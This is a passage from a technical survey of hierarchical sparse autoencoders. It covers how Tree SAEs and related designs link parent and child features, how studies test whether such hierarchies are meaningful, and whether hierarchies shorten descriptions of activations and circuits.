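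The score depends on what the probe learns, which is a weakness. For example, suppose *animal* and *elephant* have the perpendicular directions $a$ and $e$. If the probe points from the average of all other inputs to the average elephant, its dot product is 0.64 with $a$ and 0.76 with $e$. The pair scores 0.64 and would probably pass. But a probe that separates elephants from everything else by the widest possible margin points along $e$ alone, because other animals also contain $a$, and the true parent scores zero. Cao and colleagues rejected the child's encoder direction as an estimate of the true direction for a similar reason, since it is nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction. A trained probe can have the same fault to a lesser degree.

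### Tree SAE: a gate between parent and child

The Tree SAE keeps all its features in one dictionary and divides them into two or four levels. A feature's parent can be at any more general level, or the feature can have no parent. A gate sets a child to zero when its parent is inactive:

$$c_i^* = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } i \text{ has no parent, or its parent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

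The gate applies again at each level, so a feature can be active only if all its ancestors are.

The loss is the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE, applied to these levels. The gate prevents an elephant feature from switching off its parent, *animal*, but it opens for any parent activation above zero. The animal feature could therefore drop to 0.01 on elephants while a child that points along $a + e$ reconstructs the rest. The nested loss discourages this, because the first level's squared error on an elephant would rise from 1 to about 1.98.

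The gate may also help create false pairs. If training assigns a political feature to a parent feature for time, the child can be active on "Republican" only when the parent is too. The easiest solution may be for the time feature to respond weakly to political words. Cao and colleagues saw this weak response but didn't test whether the gate caused it.

They also offer a proof that the gate and the nested loss together make a parent align with its child's concept. The proof covers one parent, one child and a single true concept. In this setting, training ends either with both features pointing partly toward the concept or with the parent alone representing it. The second outcome has the lower loss when the two features are perpendicular, as the proof roughly assumes. The proof therefore explains why a parent would align with its child's concept, but not why it would stay general. A real parent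 must also reconstruct many other inputs, which should keep it from specializing in one child.

### Moving dead children to new parents

A feature is *dead* if it is almost never active. Gating makes dead features more likely, because a child gets little training if its parent is rarely active. The Tree SAE therefore moves dead children to other parents during training. It adds up the loss on the inputs where each parent is active and gives more children to parents with a higher total.

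For example, suppose two parents have totals of 90 and 30, with four children to assign. The first child goes to the first parent. With a second child, that parent would have 45 per child, still more than the other parent's 30, so it gets that one too. One more child would then leave either parent with 30 per child, so each gets one of the remaining two, for a final split of three to one. Cao and colleagues proved that this procedure makes the smallest share per child as large as possible.

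The procedure runs every 3,000 steps and moves only features that have been inactive for 10 million tokens. To qualify, a parent must be active at least once in 50,000 tokens. Halfway through training, any features that are still dead are removed from the hierarchy, so they no longer have parents and can activate freely.

In a test with four levels and an L0 of 32, moving children brought the share of dead features almost to zero at every level. Without it, 8% remained dead at one level. Yet Cao and colleagues list a high number of dead features as a limitation of the design. This may be because the test applied an additional loss for reviving dead features to every level, while the main experiments applied it only to the first, which improved reconstruction but left more features dead. Cao and colleagues suggest that a softer gate might solve the problem better than cleverer ways of assigning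 children.

### Tree SAE results on GPT-2 Small

The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model than Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had about 24,600 features and was trained on 500 million tokens. Tree SAEs avoided absorption and splitting about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, and both did better than TopK SAEs. MP-SAEs did worse than TopK SAEs on both tests, but they reconstructed activations the most accurately. Tree SAEs came second in reconstruction, ahead of Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

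To compare the hierarchies, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each dictionary. They found each parent's children either by activation coverage or, for Tree SAEs, from the stored links. They counted a pair as hierarchical if both features were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had considerably more such pairs than the other designs, even when the researchers used coverage to find the children in every design. Tree SAEs scored slightly higher with the stored links than with coverage.

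The Matryoshka SAE is a useful comparison because it uses the same kind of loss as the Tree SAE and had nearly the same number of active features at each level. The main remaining differences are the gate and the changing links, so these probably account for most of the gain. However, the test measures the property that the Tree SAE was designed to improve, on the assumption that parents point toward their children's concepts. People checked only a few examples of the extra pairs to see whether they make sense. In one example, the tree separates company names from a more general feature and divides them further.

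Sibling features in Tree SAEs were active together less than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that the children cover different cases of their parent. Those cases could be subtypes, but the result would fit equally well if they were regions of a continuous shape.

### What the links guarantee

The three designs leave different parts of the hierarchy to training:

| | H-SAE | HSAE | Tree SAE |
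|---|---|---|---|
| Child is active only with its parent | Guaranteed | Learned, and true 77% of the time in Gemma-2-2B's layer 13 | Guaranteed |
| Choice of parent | Fixed before training | Chosen by similarity and revised regularly | Changed only for dead children |
| Children per parent | 16 or 64 | Depends on similarity | Depends on the parent's loss |
| Weight on reconstruction without the children | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
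| Related meanings | Learned | Learned | Learned |

Perfect activation coverage in an H-SAE or a Tree SAE is not evidence about the language model, because the architecture guarantees it for any two features it links. The HSAE's 77% is more informative because its parents and children belong to separate SAEs, so a child could activate without its parent.

Training parent and child features to have related meanings is harder than training them to be active together. Grandien and colleagues tested H-SAEs on image embeddings and found that parents and children were active together as designed, but that the hierarchy had little meaning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Tree SAEs also contain links that violate the method's reconstruction condition.

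A wrong link does more damage in some designs than in others. In an HSAE, it adds a small penalty until the next update, when the child can move to a different parent. An H-SAE can't move a child, so the meaning of either the parent or the child has to change. In a Tree SAE, only dead features move, so a wrongly placed child keeps its parent if it is active often enough.

All three also build trees, so none of them can place a single *elephant calf* feature under both *elephant* and *young animal*. An H-SAE could learn the concept twice, once in each expert, while an HSAE or a Tree SAE would have to place the feature under only one parent or use two features.

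## How can one tell whether a learned hierarchy is meaningful?

The unrelated pairs in Tree SAEs show that activation coverage alone can't establish that a hierarchy is meaningful. Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features and used images to test six kinds of SAE against them. Even a plain TopK SAE contained many sensible parent and child features. But most of the hierarchies were only about two levels deep, and some parent features became less active as their children became more active. These tests use no labelled data, so they can't establish that the features match the model's own concepts. Synthetic data with known concepts can help test whether features match concepts.

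### Seven requirements

Each feature in a hierarchy should correspond to a concept that people can understand. Grandien and colleagues approximate this with a *monosemanticity score*, the average similarity between the images that activate a feature:

$$s(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \mathrm{sim}(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1; $e_i$ is the vision model's vector for that image; and sim is cosine similarity. Images with stronger activations get more weight.

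Two further requirements concern a feature's place in the graph. A child should be more specific than its parent, which in practice means a higher monosemanticity score. If images of tennis have an average similarity of 0.55 and images of tennis rackets 0.70, the pair meets this requirement. Siblings such as *tennis racket* and *tennis serve* should also resemble each other, since they share a parent.

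The other four requirements depend on how strongly the features respond to individual images. Suppose a *tennis* feature and its only child, *tennis racket*, have these activations, and neither is active on any other image:

| Image | Tennis | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|
| Racket lying on a court | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Player serving | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Distant view of a match | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Racket in a shop window | 0 | 0.1 |
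| Empty court | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tennis ball | 0.4 | 0 |

The pair would then score as follows:

| Requirement | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | Share of the child's images on which the parent is active (activation coverage) | 3 of 4 |
| Activation dominance | Share of images with both active on which the parent is at least as strong | 2 of 3 |
| Frequent refinement | Share of the parent's images on which at least one child is active | 3 of 5 |
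| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, on images where a child is active | 0.2 |

A good hierarchy doesn't need perfect scores on all four. An empty tennis court involves tennis but no racket, so *tennis* should sometimes be active alone. The child may also be stronger than the parent with good reason. Grandien and colleagues found a feature for eggs beneath one for chickens, and the evidence for an egg can be stronger than the evidence that a chicken laid it.

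A more serious weakness of the specificity test is that a parent feature that responds to unrelated images also has a low monosemanticity score, so almost any coherent child would look more specific. Grandien and colleagues therefore advise checking that the features are interpretable before trusting the other scores. They also tried the test on the ImageNet tree, using class membership instead of activations, and the child was more specific than its parent in 94% of links. That is reassuring, but ImageNet's categories are all coherent to begin with.

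### Drawing the graph

Of the six SAEs, only the H-SAE stores links between its features. For the rest, the researchers had to infer the links from activations. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, had already done this for a Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP. Their rule is a weighted form of activation coverage:

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\text{sum of the child's activations where the parent is also active}}{\text{sum of all the child's activations}}$$

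Feature $p$ becomes a parent of feature $c$ if $C_{pc}$ reaches a chosen threshold. The tennis pair has an ordinary coverage of 75%, but its weighted coverage is $1.8/1.9$, or 95%, because the racket feature was barely active on the one image that the tennis feature missed.

Wittenmayer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75, the lowest value that avoided false children in the hierarchies they inspected. They also applied the SAE to small patches of each image instead of the whole image. Cows and fields seldom appear in the same patch, even when they appear in the same image, which makes *cow* less likely to become a child of *field*. Parts of objects still count as children, so a turtle's shell can belong under *turtle*.

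Grandien and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9, but their CLIP and DINOv2 vectors each describe a whole image, so a surfboard feature could still end up under a feature for the sea. To clean up the graph, they removed features active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, small isolated groups, and any feature whose children made up more than 5% of the dictionary. This last step should catch features that are active almost everywhere, like the "PCA feature" that Cao and colleagues found in a Tree SAE.

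The threshold only allows links with a weighted coverage of at least 90%, so coverage is high by design. The method can't link a parent to a child that has fully absorbed it, so full absorption makes the graph smaller but doesn't lower its coverage score.

### Six SAEs on three vision models

Grandien and colleagues trained the SAEs on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image-processing activations of Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that accepts both images and text. Each SAE had about 6,144 features, with 64 active at a time. They drew the graphs from one set of images and scored them on another. The SAEs included both designs called Matryoshka, one with nested dictionaries and one with nested sparsity levels. They also included EWG-SAE, which divides its features into groups and penalizes activations more heavily in some groups than in others. The average graph sizes over three training runs were:

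| | Features in graph: CLIP | Features in graph: DINOv2 | Features in graph: Gemma-4 E2B | At level 3 or deeper: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 833 | 854 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 465 | 1,096 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 428 | 639 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,905 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 245 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 6,137 | 6,137 | 0 |

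About a third of the plain TopK SAE's features enter the CLIP graph, and they score well on specificity and on similarity between siblings, so a hierarchy can emerge without any special architecture. But parents like *tennis* in this SAE are often active without any of their children, and the strengths of parent and child are poorly matched.

Nesting the dictionaries made parent and child features active together more consistently, but the children were more specific than their parents no more often than chance would predict. The same design did better on first letters in Gemma-2-2B, where it showed low absorption. The two tests measure different things, since an SAE can keep a general feature active without learning good specific features beneath it.

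Only nested sparsity produced many features below the second level, and not all of that depth is useful. Features at the second level were clearly more specific than those at the first, but specificity hardly changed further down. Many siblings were also near-duplicates. About 1,700 features, roughly half of the CLIP graph, had a sibling with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5. These near-duplicates raise the sibling score because it increases with the similarity between siblings.

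The H-SAE's child features often responded to no recognizable concept, and the parents usually had higher specificity scores than their children. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. This may be partly because the H-SAE had only 361 top-level features and each image activated 32 of them, so the average parent was active on 9% of all images. In Muchane and colleagues' main language-model experiment, 32 of 16,384 top-level features were active, or about 0.2%. The result is therefore strong evidence against this H-SAE but weaker evidence against the design.

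The graph for MP-SAE on CLIP is probably empty because matching pursuit seldom selects two features with similar directions for the same input. When Grandien and colleagues instead linked features by the similarity measure that Bricken and colleagues had used to compare dictionaries, they obtained a graph of 504 features. The child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the graph's links, and the average coverage was 12%. So the usual method doesn't seem to be missing a hierarchy in MP-SAE's features.

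The comparison between designs gave much the same result on all three vision models and at different thresholds. But Grandien and colleagues used only images, and a language model's features could behave differently. Their measures of meaning also depend on what a vision model represents as similar. In one CLIP hierarchy, *pool* has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for different things. Such a group may be an accurate description of CLIP but a poor taxonomy.

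### When a strong child weakens its parent

In the absorption described so far, a child feature switches off its parent. Grandien and colleagues also found a gradual version, which they call *soft absorption*. Both features are active, but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger.

The absorption proof shows how this can happen. In the partly absorbed SAE from that proof, the animal feature's encoder reads $a - \delta e$. If an input contains *animal* at strength $z_a$ and *elephant* at strength $z_e$, the animal feature's activation is

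$$z_a - \delta z_e$$

With $\delta = 0.4$ and $z_a = 1$, the animal feature's activation is 0.8 for a faint elephant of strength 0.5 and 0.4 for a vivid one of strength 1.5. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Anyone who used this activation to judge how clearly an image shows an animal would rank these two images in the wrong order.

The tennis example shows the same pattern. On the three images where both features are active, *tennis* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while *tennis racket* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a rank correlation of −1. Adding the shop window, where both values are low, raises the correlation to 0.2. A positive correlation can therefore hide soft absorption, and averaging over many parents can hide it too. All the SAE types that Grandien and colleagues could score had a positive average correlation, but each also had a substantial number of parents with a negative one. Matryoshka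 training reduced full absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption.

The vision model may itself represent less of *tennis* in a close-up of a racket, so a negative correlation doesn't prove that the SAE caused it. A linear probe for *tennis* could separate the two explanations. If the probe's output stays level while the feature's activation falls, the SAE has moved part of the concept into the child feature. If both fall, the SAE is reproducing what the model represents.

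### Human and automated judges

People can judge whether a link between two features makes sense, but their judgments depend on what they see and how researchers word the question. Wittenmayer and colleagues showed paid volunteers 990 linked pairs of features and 110 random pairs, along with the images that most strongly activated each feature. Five people rated how closely the features in each pair were related, and rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related.

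The random pairs were a sensible control, but the researchers then excluded everyone who had rated one of them above 3 out of 5. This removed careless raters and anyone who noticed a real connection between two randomly chosen features. The remaining ratings for random pairs were therefore guaranteed to be low, so they can't serve as an independent baseline. The question was also about relatedness in general, so two sibling features could score as highly as a parent and child.

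To test the direction of the links, Wittenmayer and colleagues gave 1,000 linked pairs to GPT-5.5, a language model that also accepts images. It could say that either feature was the parent or that the relation was unclear:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| At least one feature not coherent | 273 |
| Both coherent, no clear parent | 351 |
| Clear parent, opposite to the graph | 76 |
| Clear parent, same as the graph | 300 |

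The reported accuracy is 80% (300 of the 376 pairs with a clear parent), well above the 50% expected from guessing the direction. But the judge confirmed only 30% of all the links it saw and found no clear parent in almost half of the coherent pairs. It saw only linked pairs, so we can't tell how often it would have found a parent and child in random pairs.

Automated judgments can be consistent without being correct. Chanin ran SAEBench's automated test of feature labels five times on the same SAE and got nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin couldn't check the test against known answers, because synthetic concepts are directions with no descriptions in words. An automated judge of hierarchies may also approve a link, such as the one between elephants and animals, because it fits human categories, whether or not the model under study uses them.

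### Data with a known hierarchy

Synthetic data avoids the need for a judge, since the researcher decides which concept is the parent of which. It also shows whether an SAE has found the concepts at all, and in Plascencia's experiment the SAEs mostly had not. After the 200 original training runs, Plascencia trained another 3,300 SAEs by a faster and more common method, covering every planned combination of dictionary size, sparsity penalty and share of nested pairs. None recovered the full dictionary. In the best settings, 4.6% of the concepts had a close match when there were no nested pairs, and 4.5% did when every concept was in a nested pair.

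That near-equality doesn't establish that hierarchy does no harm, because nesting made the children much rarer as well as dependent on a parent, and the two effects could have masked each other. Each independent concept was present in one input out of 32. A nested child was present in only one of 1,024, because both its own draw and its parent's had to succeed.

The SAEs were also far from sparse. In the original runs, the share of features active on an input was 10 to 28 times the share of concepts present. SAEs this dense are a poor test of absorption, but they show why coverage needs a baseline. In several of them, almost half of the features are active on each input, so two unrelated features will have a coverage of nearly 50% by chance.

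*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can occur only with its parent, siblings never occur together, and some concepts are much more common than others. The SAEs have 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

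Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries recovered the concepts best. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used each feature to detect its closest concept, these SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.97, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. The Matryoshka SAEs also did best in a version with deeper trees, which had two children per parent and up to six steps from top to bottom.

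MP-SAEs again reconstructed the vectors best but recovered the concepts poorly. Packing the same concepts into fewer dimensions makes their directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, the MP-SAEs' reconstructions improved, but their features matched the concepts less well. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the reconstruction error. This result is a reason to be more cautious about Costa and colleagues' success, which came from a much smaller synthetic tree.

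SynthSAEBench is favorable to SAEs in one respect, because every concept is a single direction and the hierarchies are true trees. An SAE that fails there is unlikely to do better on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail on circles or other shapes. The benchmark scores each feature separately and doesn't check the links between features, but one could use its data to do so by building a graph from an SAE's activations and counting how many of the known links it contains. The data could also reveal soft absorption, because each child's strength in them rises with its parent's. If a parent feature became weaker as its child became stronger, the SAE would have to be the cause.

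### Repeating the training

The graphs that Grandien and colleagues drew were similar in size across random seeds. For the TopK SAE on CLIP, the number of features averaged 2,120, with a standard deviation of only 42. The exception was the MP-SAE on Gemma-4, whose graph appeared in two of three runs. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process, but stable counts can't establish that. One run might place *racket* under *tennis* and another under *sports equipment*, and the two graphs would still have the same number of features and links.

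Paulo and Belrose's 2025 study of SAEs trained on the same data suggests that a learned hierarchy may change from one training run to the next. A stricter test would match features between two runs by the inputs that activate them, then count how many parent-child links appear in both. It should also count the features without a match, because leaving them out could make the hierarchy look more stable than it is.

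Differences between seeds also affect which design appears best. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures distinguished the versions reliably, and four of those concerned reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed. A small advantage for a hierarchical SAE in a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

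### Controls for a claim of hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues' study includes several of the controls that such a claim needs, including a plain SAE, separate images for drawing and scoring the graph, and a check for duplicate siblings. A fuller set would be:

| Control | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|
| Random pairs with the same activation frequencies as the linked features | Very common features that cover many others by chance |
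| A plain SAE of the same size and L0, with its links drawn by the same rule | Crediting an architecture with structure that arises without it |
| The share of all features in the graph | A good average from a small, selected part of the dictionary |
| Overlap among siblings and between parent and child | Counting near-duplicates as extra levels |
| Inputs that contain the parent concept but none of the known children | Treating a broad feature as a concept when it only combines its children |
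| The share of links that recur with new seeds | Reading meaning into arbitrary divisions |
| Synthetic data with known links | Links that the method invents or misses |
| Linked and random pairs shown to judges in both orders | Judges who see a parent and child everywhere |

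## How much shorter does a hierarchy make the description of one activation?

A hierarchy that passed all of these tests would still be of limited use if it didn't make activations easier to describe. One way to measure this is *description length*, the number of bits it takes to state something in an agreed code. Each bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, so naming one feature out of $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ takes 14 bits. A hierarchy shortens the description a lot when the active features share a few parents, but hardly at all when they are scattered across many.

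### The codebook and the message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activation vectors to another person. The sender first transmits the decoder, which contains the direction of each feature. For each input, the sender then transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the vector approximately. Among SAEs whose error stays within a chosen limit, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. They call it an MDL-SAE, after the statistical principle of minimum description length.

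The sender sends the codebook once and a message for each activation. For Gemma-2-2B, a codebook of 16,384 directions, each with 2,304 entries at 8 bits per entry, takes about 300 million bits, while a message with 50 active features takes fewer than 1,000. Over 500 million tokens the codebook is less than 0.1% of the total, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out. For someone who wants to understand only a few inputs, the codebook accounts for nearly all the bits.

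### Neither the sparsest dictionary nor the smallest

With $D$ features in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each activation, a message takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the same accuracy with fewer active features usually requires a larger dictionary, and each name then gets longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways to send one of GPT-2's activation vectors, with 7 bits per number:

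| What the sender transmits | Numbers sent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Features of an existing SAE with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| The raw activation vector | 768 | 5,376 |
| One feature for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 13,993 |

The last figure is too high. According to a reply under its forum version, *Interpretability as Compression* multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to name the text by 7. The paper's own formula adds the 7 instead, giving 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's message. The comparison also favors the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing. The figures are calculated for one existing SAE, since the paper trained none on a language model.

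They trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, varying the dictionary size and L0 while holding the squared error at 0.0150. Very sparse SAEs with large dictionaries learned features that looked like whole digits from the data, and much of each description was needed to identify which features were active. SAEs with small dictionaries learned fragments of digits, so their descriptions had to include many activations. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This result supports choosing a dictionary by description length, but it doesn't test a hierarchy, because a stroke is a part of a digit and not a more general kind of digit.

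An earlier note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) had proposed counting the information in the dictionary and the code together. On synthetic data, dictionaries with the true number of features gave the best trade-off between error and total information. The note called the result preliminary and left open whether real activations show the same pattern.

### Splitting and absorption, counted in bits

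If a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs, the best code needs an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input to state whether it is active. Rare features cost little, because the usual answer, "inactive", gets a very short codeword.

Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to decide when feature splitting is worthwhile. Suppose 10% of inputs contain something blue, 10% contain a square, and the two are independent. Separate features for blue and square take 0.938 bits per input. Adding a joint feature for blue squares lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. The joint feature saves bits only when more than about a quarter of the blue inputs also contain a square. It lowers L0 however rarely the two coincide, so minimizing description length instead of L0 would prevent some splitting, but not all.

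The two measures also disagree about hierarchies. A hierarchical code first states whether there is an animal, and only if there is one does it state whether the animal is an elephant. With the usual frequencies of 20% and 5%, this takes $H(0.20) + 0.20\,H(0.25)$ bits:

| Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, with both features faithful | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Flat, with the animal feature absorbed | 0.20 | 0.896 |
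| Hierarchical | 0.25 | 0.884 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the hierarchical code is always shorter than the absorbed one, even though its L0 is higher. In this example, it is only 1% shorter. It is 12% shorter than the faithful flat code, but absorption already achieves most of that reduction.

The table also treats features as either on or off. In practice, the hierarchical code has to include a second feature strength for every elephant input. If each strength takes 7 bits, this adds 0.35 bits per input on average, far more than the 0.012 bits the code saves over absorption. The second strength is worth encoding only if it improves the reconstruction, for example because the strengths of *animal* and *elephant* vary independently.

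### Fifty active features out of 16,384

A larger example shows what the saving depends on. Suppose 50 features are active out of 16,384, and the message has to state only which ones. Their order doesn't matter, so a flat code needs

$$\log_2 \binom{16{,}384}{50} \approx 486 \text{ bits}$$

Now sort the features under 1,024 parents with 16 children each. The message names the parents that have active children, and then the active children under each:

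| Bits for | 10 parents, 5 children each | 25 parents, 2 children each | 50 parents, 1 child each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the parents | 78 | 166 | 284 |
| Naming the children | 121 | 173 | 200 |
| Both together | 199 | 339 | 484 |
| Stating how many parents there are and how many children each has | 37 | 51 | 6 |
| Total | 236 | 390 | 490 |

The hierarchy halves the message when the active features cluster under ten parents. If each feature has a different parent, the hierarchy makes the message 4 bits longer, because it saves 2 bits on the names but adds 6 for the counts. Features picked at random would come close to this second case, since 50 of them would fall under about 49 parents.

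No code can avoid this trade. As Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, explain, a code whose messages can be told apart must satisfy

$$\sum_F 2^{-\text{length}(F)} \le 1$$

where $F$ runs over all possible sets of active items. Shorter messages for some sets therefore have to be balanced by longer messages for others. They also considered a binary tree, in which the message states at each fork whether the active items lie to the left, to the right or on both sides. In a tree with 16,384 leaves, reaching a single leaf this way takes 22 bits, against 14 for naming it directly. The tree pays off when several active leaves share most of the path.

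A shared parent therefore shortens the description only if its children are active together, as several attributes of one animal might be. H-SAEs and Tree SAEs mostly treat siblings as alternatives, like *elephant* and *giraffe*, so these designs are closest to the last column of the table.

A hierarchy still saves bits compared with a flat dictionary that has separate features for the parents. With the flat dictionary, the description has to list 100 active features out of 17,408, which takes about 884 bits instead of 490. The hierarchy needs fewer bits because "elephant" already implies its parent, "animal", so the description doesn't have to list both.

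If the parents have their own activations, those take up space too. At 7 bits per activation, the flat message, with 50 activations, grows to 836 bits. The clustered message, with 60, takes 656 bits, so the saving shrinks from 51% to 22%. With 50 parents, the hierarchical message takes 1,190 bits, although it also carries more information about the activation vector.

### Stopping at the parent

A hierarchy can also save bits by leaving out detail. Someone who wants only the gist of an activation could read the ten parents, which take 78 bits, and skip the children. Huang and colleagues show that if an item can be active only when its parent is, the description can stop before it reaches a leaf, so its length depends on how many items it names and not on the size of the whole tree.

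Leaving out children makes the reconstruction worse. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, calculated the exchange rate for an idealized case in which the concepts are perpendicular and equally strong, and each feature represents one of them. L0 and the expected squared error then add up to the average number of concepts present:

$$L_0 + \text{error} = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of concepts present}]$$

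Omitting a concept therefore adds its probability to the error. In the animal example, leaving out *elephant* lowers L0 from 0.25 to 0.20 and raises the error from zero to 0.05. Stopping the description at the parents works well only if they account for most of the activation's squared length. With ten parents and 50 children of equal strength, the parents would account for a sixth of it.

The parent also has to be active. Under absorption it isn't, so a reader who stopped at the general features would learn nothing about an elephant. Hedging, by contrast, makes the parent-only description more accurate on average, so training a dictionary for readers who stop early encourages hedging.

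Squared error is also a poor measure of what such a reader misses. In Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE, *divorce* is a child of *marriage*. Shortening "divorce" to "marriage" could give the wrong impression of the text, even if it caused the same error as shortening "elephant" to "animal", which is vague but true.

A commenter on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* suggested getting the coarse description from one SAE and the detailed one from another. One of the researchers replied that a single hierarchical SAE would probably be better. With separate SAEs, nothing guarantees that the detailed description refines the coarse one.

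### Are fewer bits easier to understand?

Description length leaves out much of what makes an explanation readable. A person must decode the 236-bit message before reading it, and the decoded message contains ten parent labels and 50 child labels, ten more labels than the flat list. The hierarchy organizes the labels and lets the reader skip some of them, but the bit count doesn't measure either benefit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this kind of brevity, which it calls conciseness, as one of several virtues of an explanation.

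Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately, a property they call *independent additivity*. A non-linear decoder might compress activations further, but the meaning of one feature could then depend on which others are active. With 16,384 features, there are 134 million pairs that could interact. They argue that trees keep the property because each child has only one path to the top, so a person can study one tree at a time. That argument doesn't directly apply to a graph where *elephant calf* has two parents.

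A short code can also mix concepts. Mencattini and colleagues proved that requiring each feature to represent a single concept can never improve the best combination of L0 and error, and can make it worse. In one of their examples, a dictionary has room for only two of three concepts. Replacing the feature for one concept with a joint feature for that concept and a second one lowers the error if the first concept occurs more often with the second than without it. An elephant is never present without an animal, so a joint feature always gives a lower error than a feature for *elephant* alone. However, their result uses L0, and in the animal example counting bits instead favors the code without absorption.

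They also argue that a valid measure of mixing should tend to get worse as SAEs become sparser and more accurate. Scores on SAEBench's automated test of feature labels moved in the opposite direction in 89% of their comparisons between TopK SAEs for Gemma. This doesn't settle whether the test is wrong, because the theorem concerns the least mixed SAE possible at each level of sparsity and error, while the comparisons used the SAEs that training produced.

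Absorption is a bigger problem for a reader than the bit counts suggest. The absorbed code is only 0.012 bits longer than the hierarchical one, but the calculation leaves out the codebook, which is where the hidden exceptions to the absorbed code's *animal* label belong.

Using the shorter description also requires learning the hierarchy. Recording which of 1,024 parents each feature belongs to takes at most 10 bits per feature, or about 164,000 bits in total. For a computer, a saving of 250 bits per message offsets this after about 660 clustered inputs, but a person also has to learn what the parents mean.

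*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how new concepts affect readers. Participants used written rules to answer questions about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed. Some rules gave a name to a recurring combination of conditions, while others spelled it out each time. The names slowed people down, although the researchers had expected them to save time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on the experiments, found that people answered about 15 seconds faster on the food questions and 12 seconds faster on the medical ones when the rules spelled the conditions out. Accuracy changed much less than speed.

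Each question involved a different alien, to discourage people from carrying over what they had learned, so they had little chance to save as much effort by using a name as they had put into learning it. A parent feature such as *animal* would take less effort, because people already know the word and would meet the feature on many inputs. The experiment is more a reason for caution about parent features that no familiar word describes, because a reader has to learn these from examples before the shorter description helps.

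## Does a hierarchy shorten the account of how a model computes an answer?

A hierarchy shortens the account of a computation if the features under one parent have similar effects on the rest of the model, because one statement about the parent can then replace many about its children. Features can have similar meanings, or be active on the same inputs, without having similar effects. Researchers group features by hand to make diagrams of computations readable, but how much those groups leave out is largely unknown.

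### Features as nodes, influence as edges

A *feature circuit* is a diagram of how a model gets from an input to a particular answer. Its nodes are features, usually from several layers, and an edge joins two features if changing the earlier one changes the later one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such circuits for Pythia-70M. In one example, they measured how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The teacher". A feature's *indirect effect* is how much this preference changes when the feature is set to the value it has for "The teachers". Measuring every feature this way would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients and kept the nodes and edges whose effects were above a threshold.

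To score a circuit $C$, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything fixed at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The feature circuits had an advantage in this comparison because some of their nodes were SAE errors, and a single error node contains everything an SAE failed to reconstruct at that point. Removing the errors for the activation vectors passed between layers severely disrupted the model.

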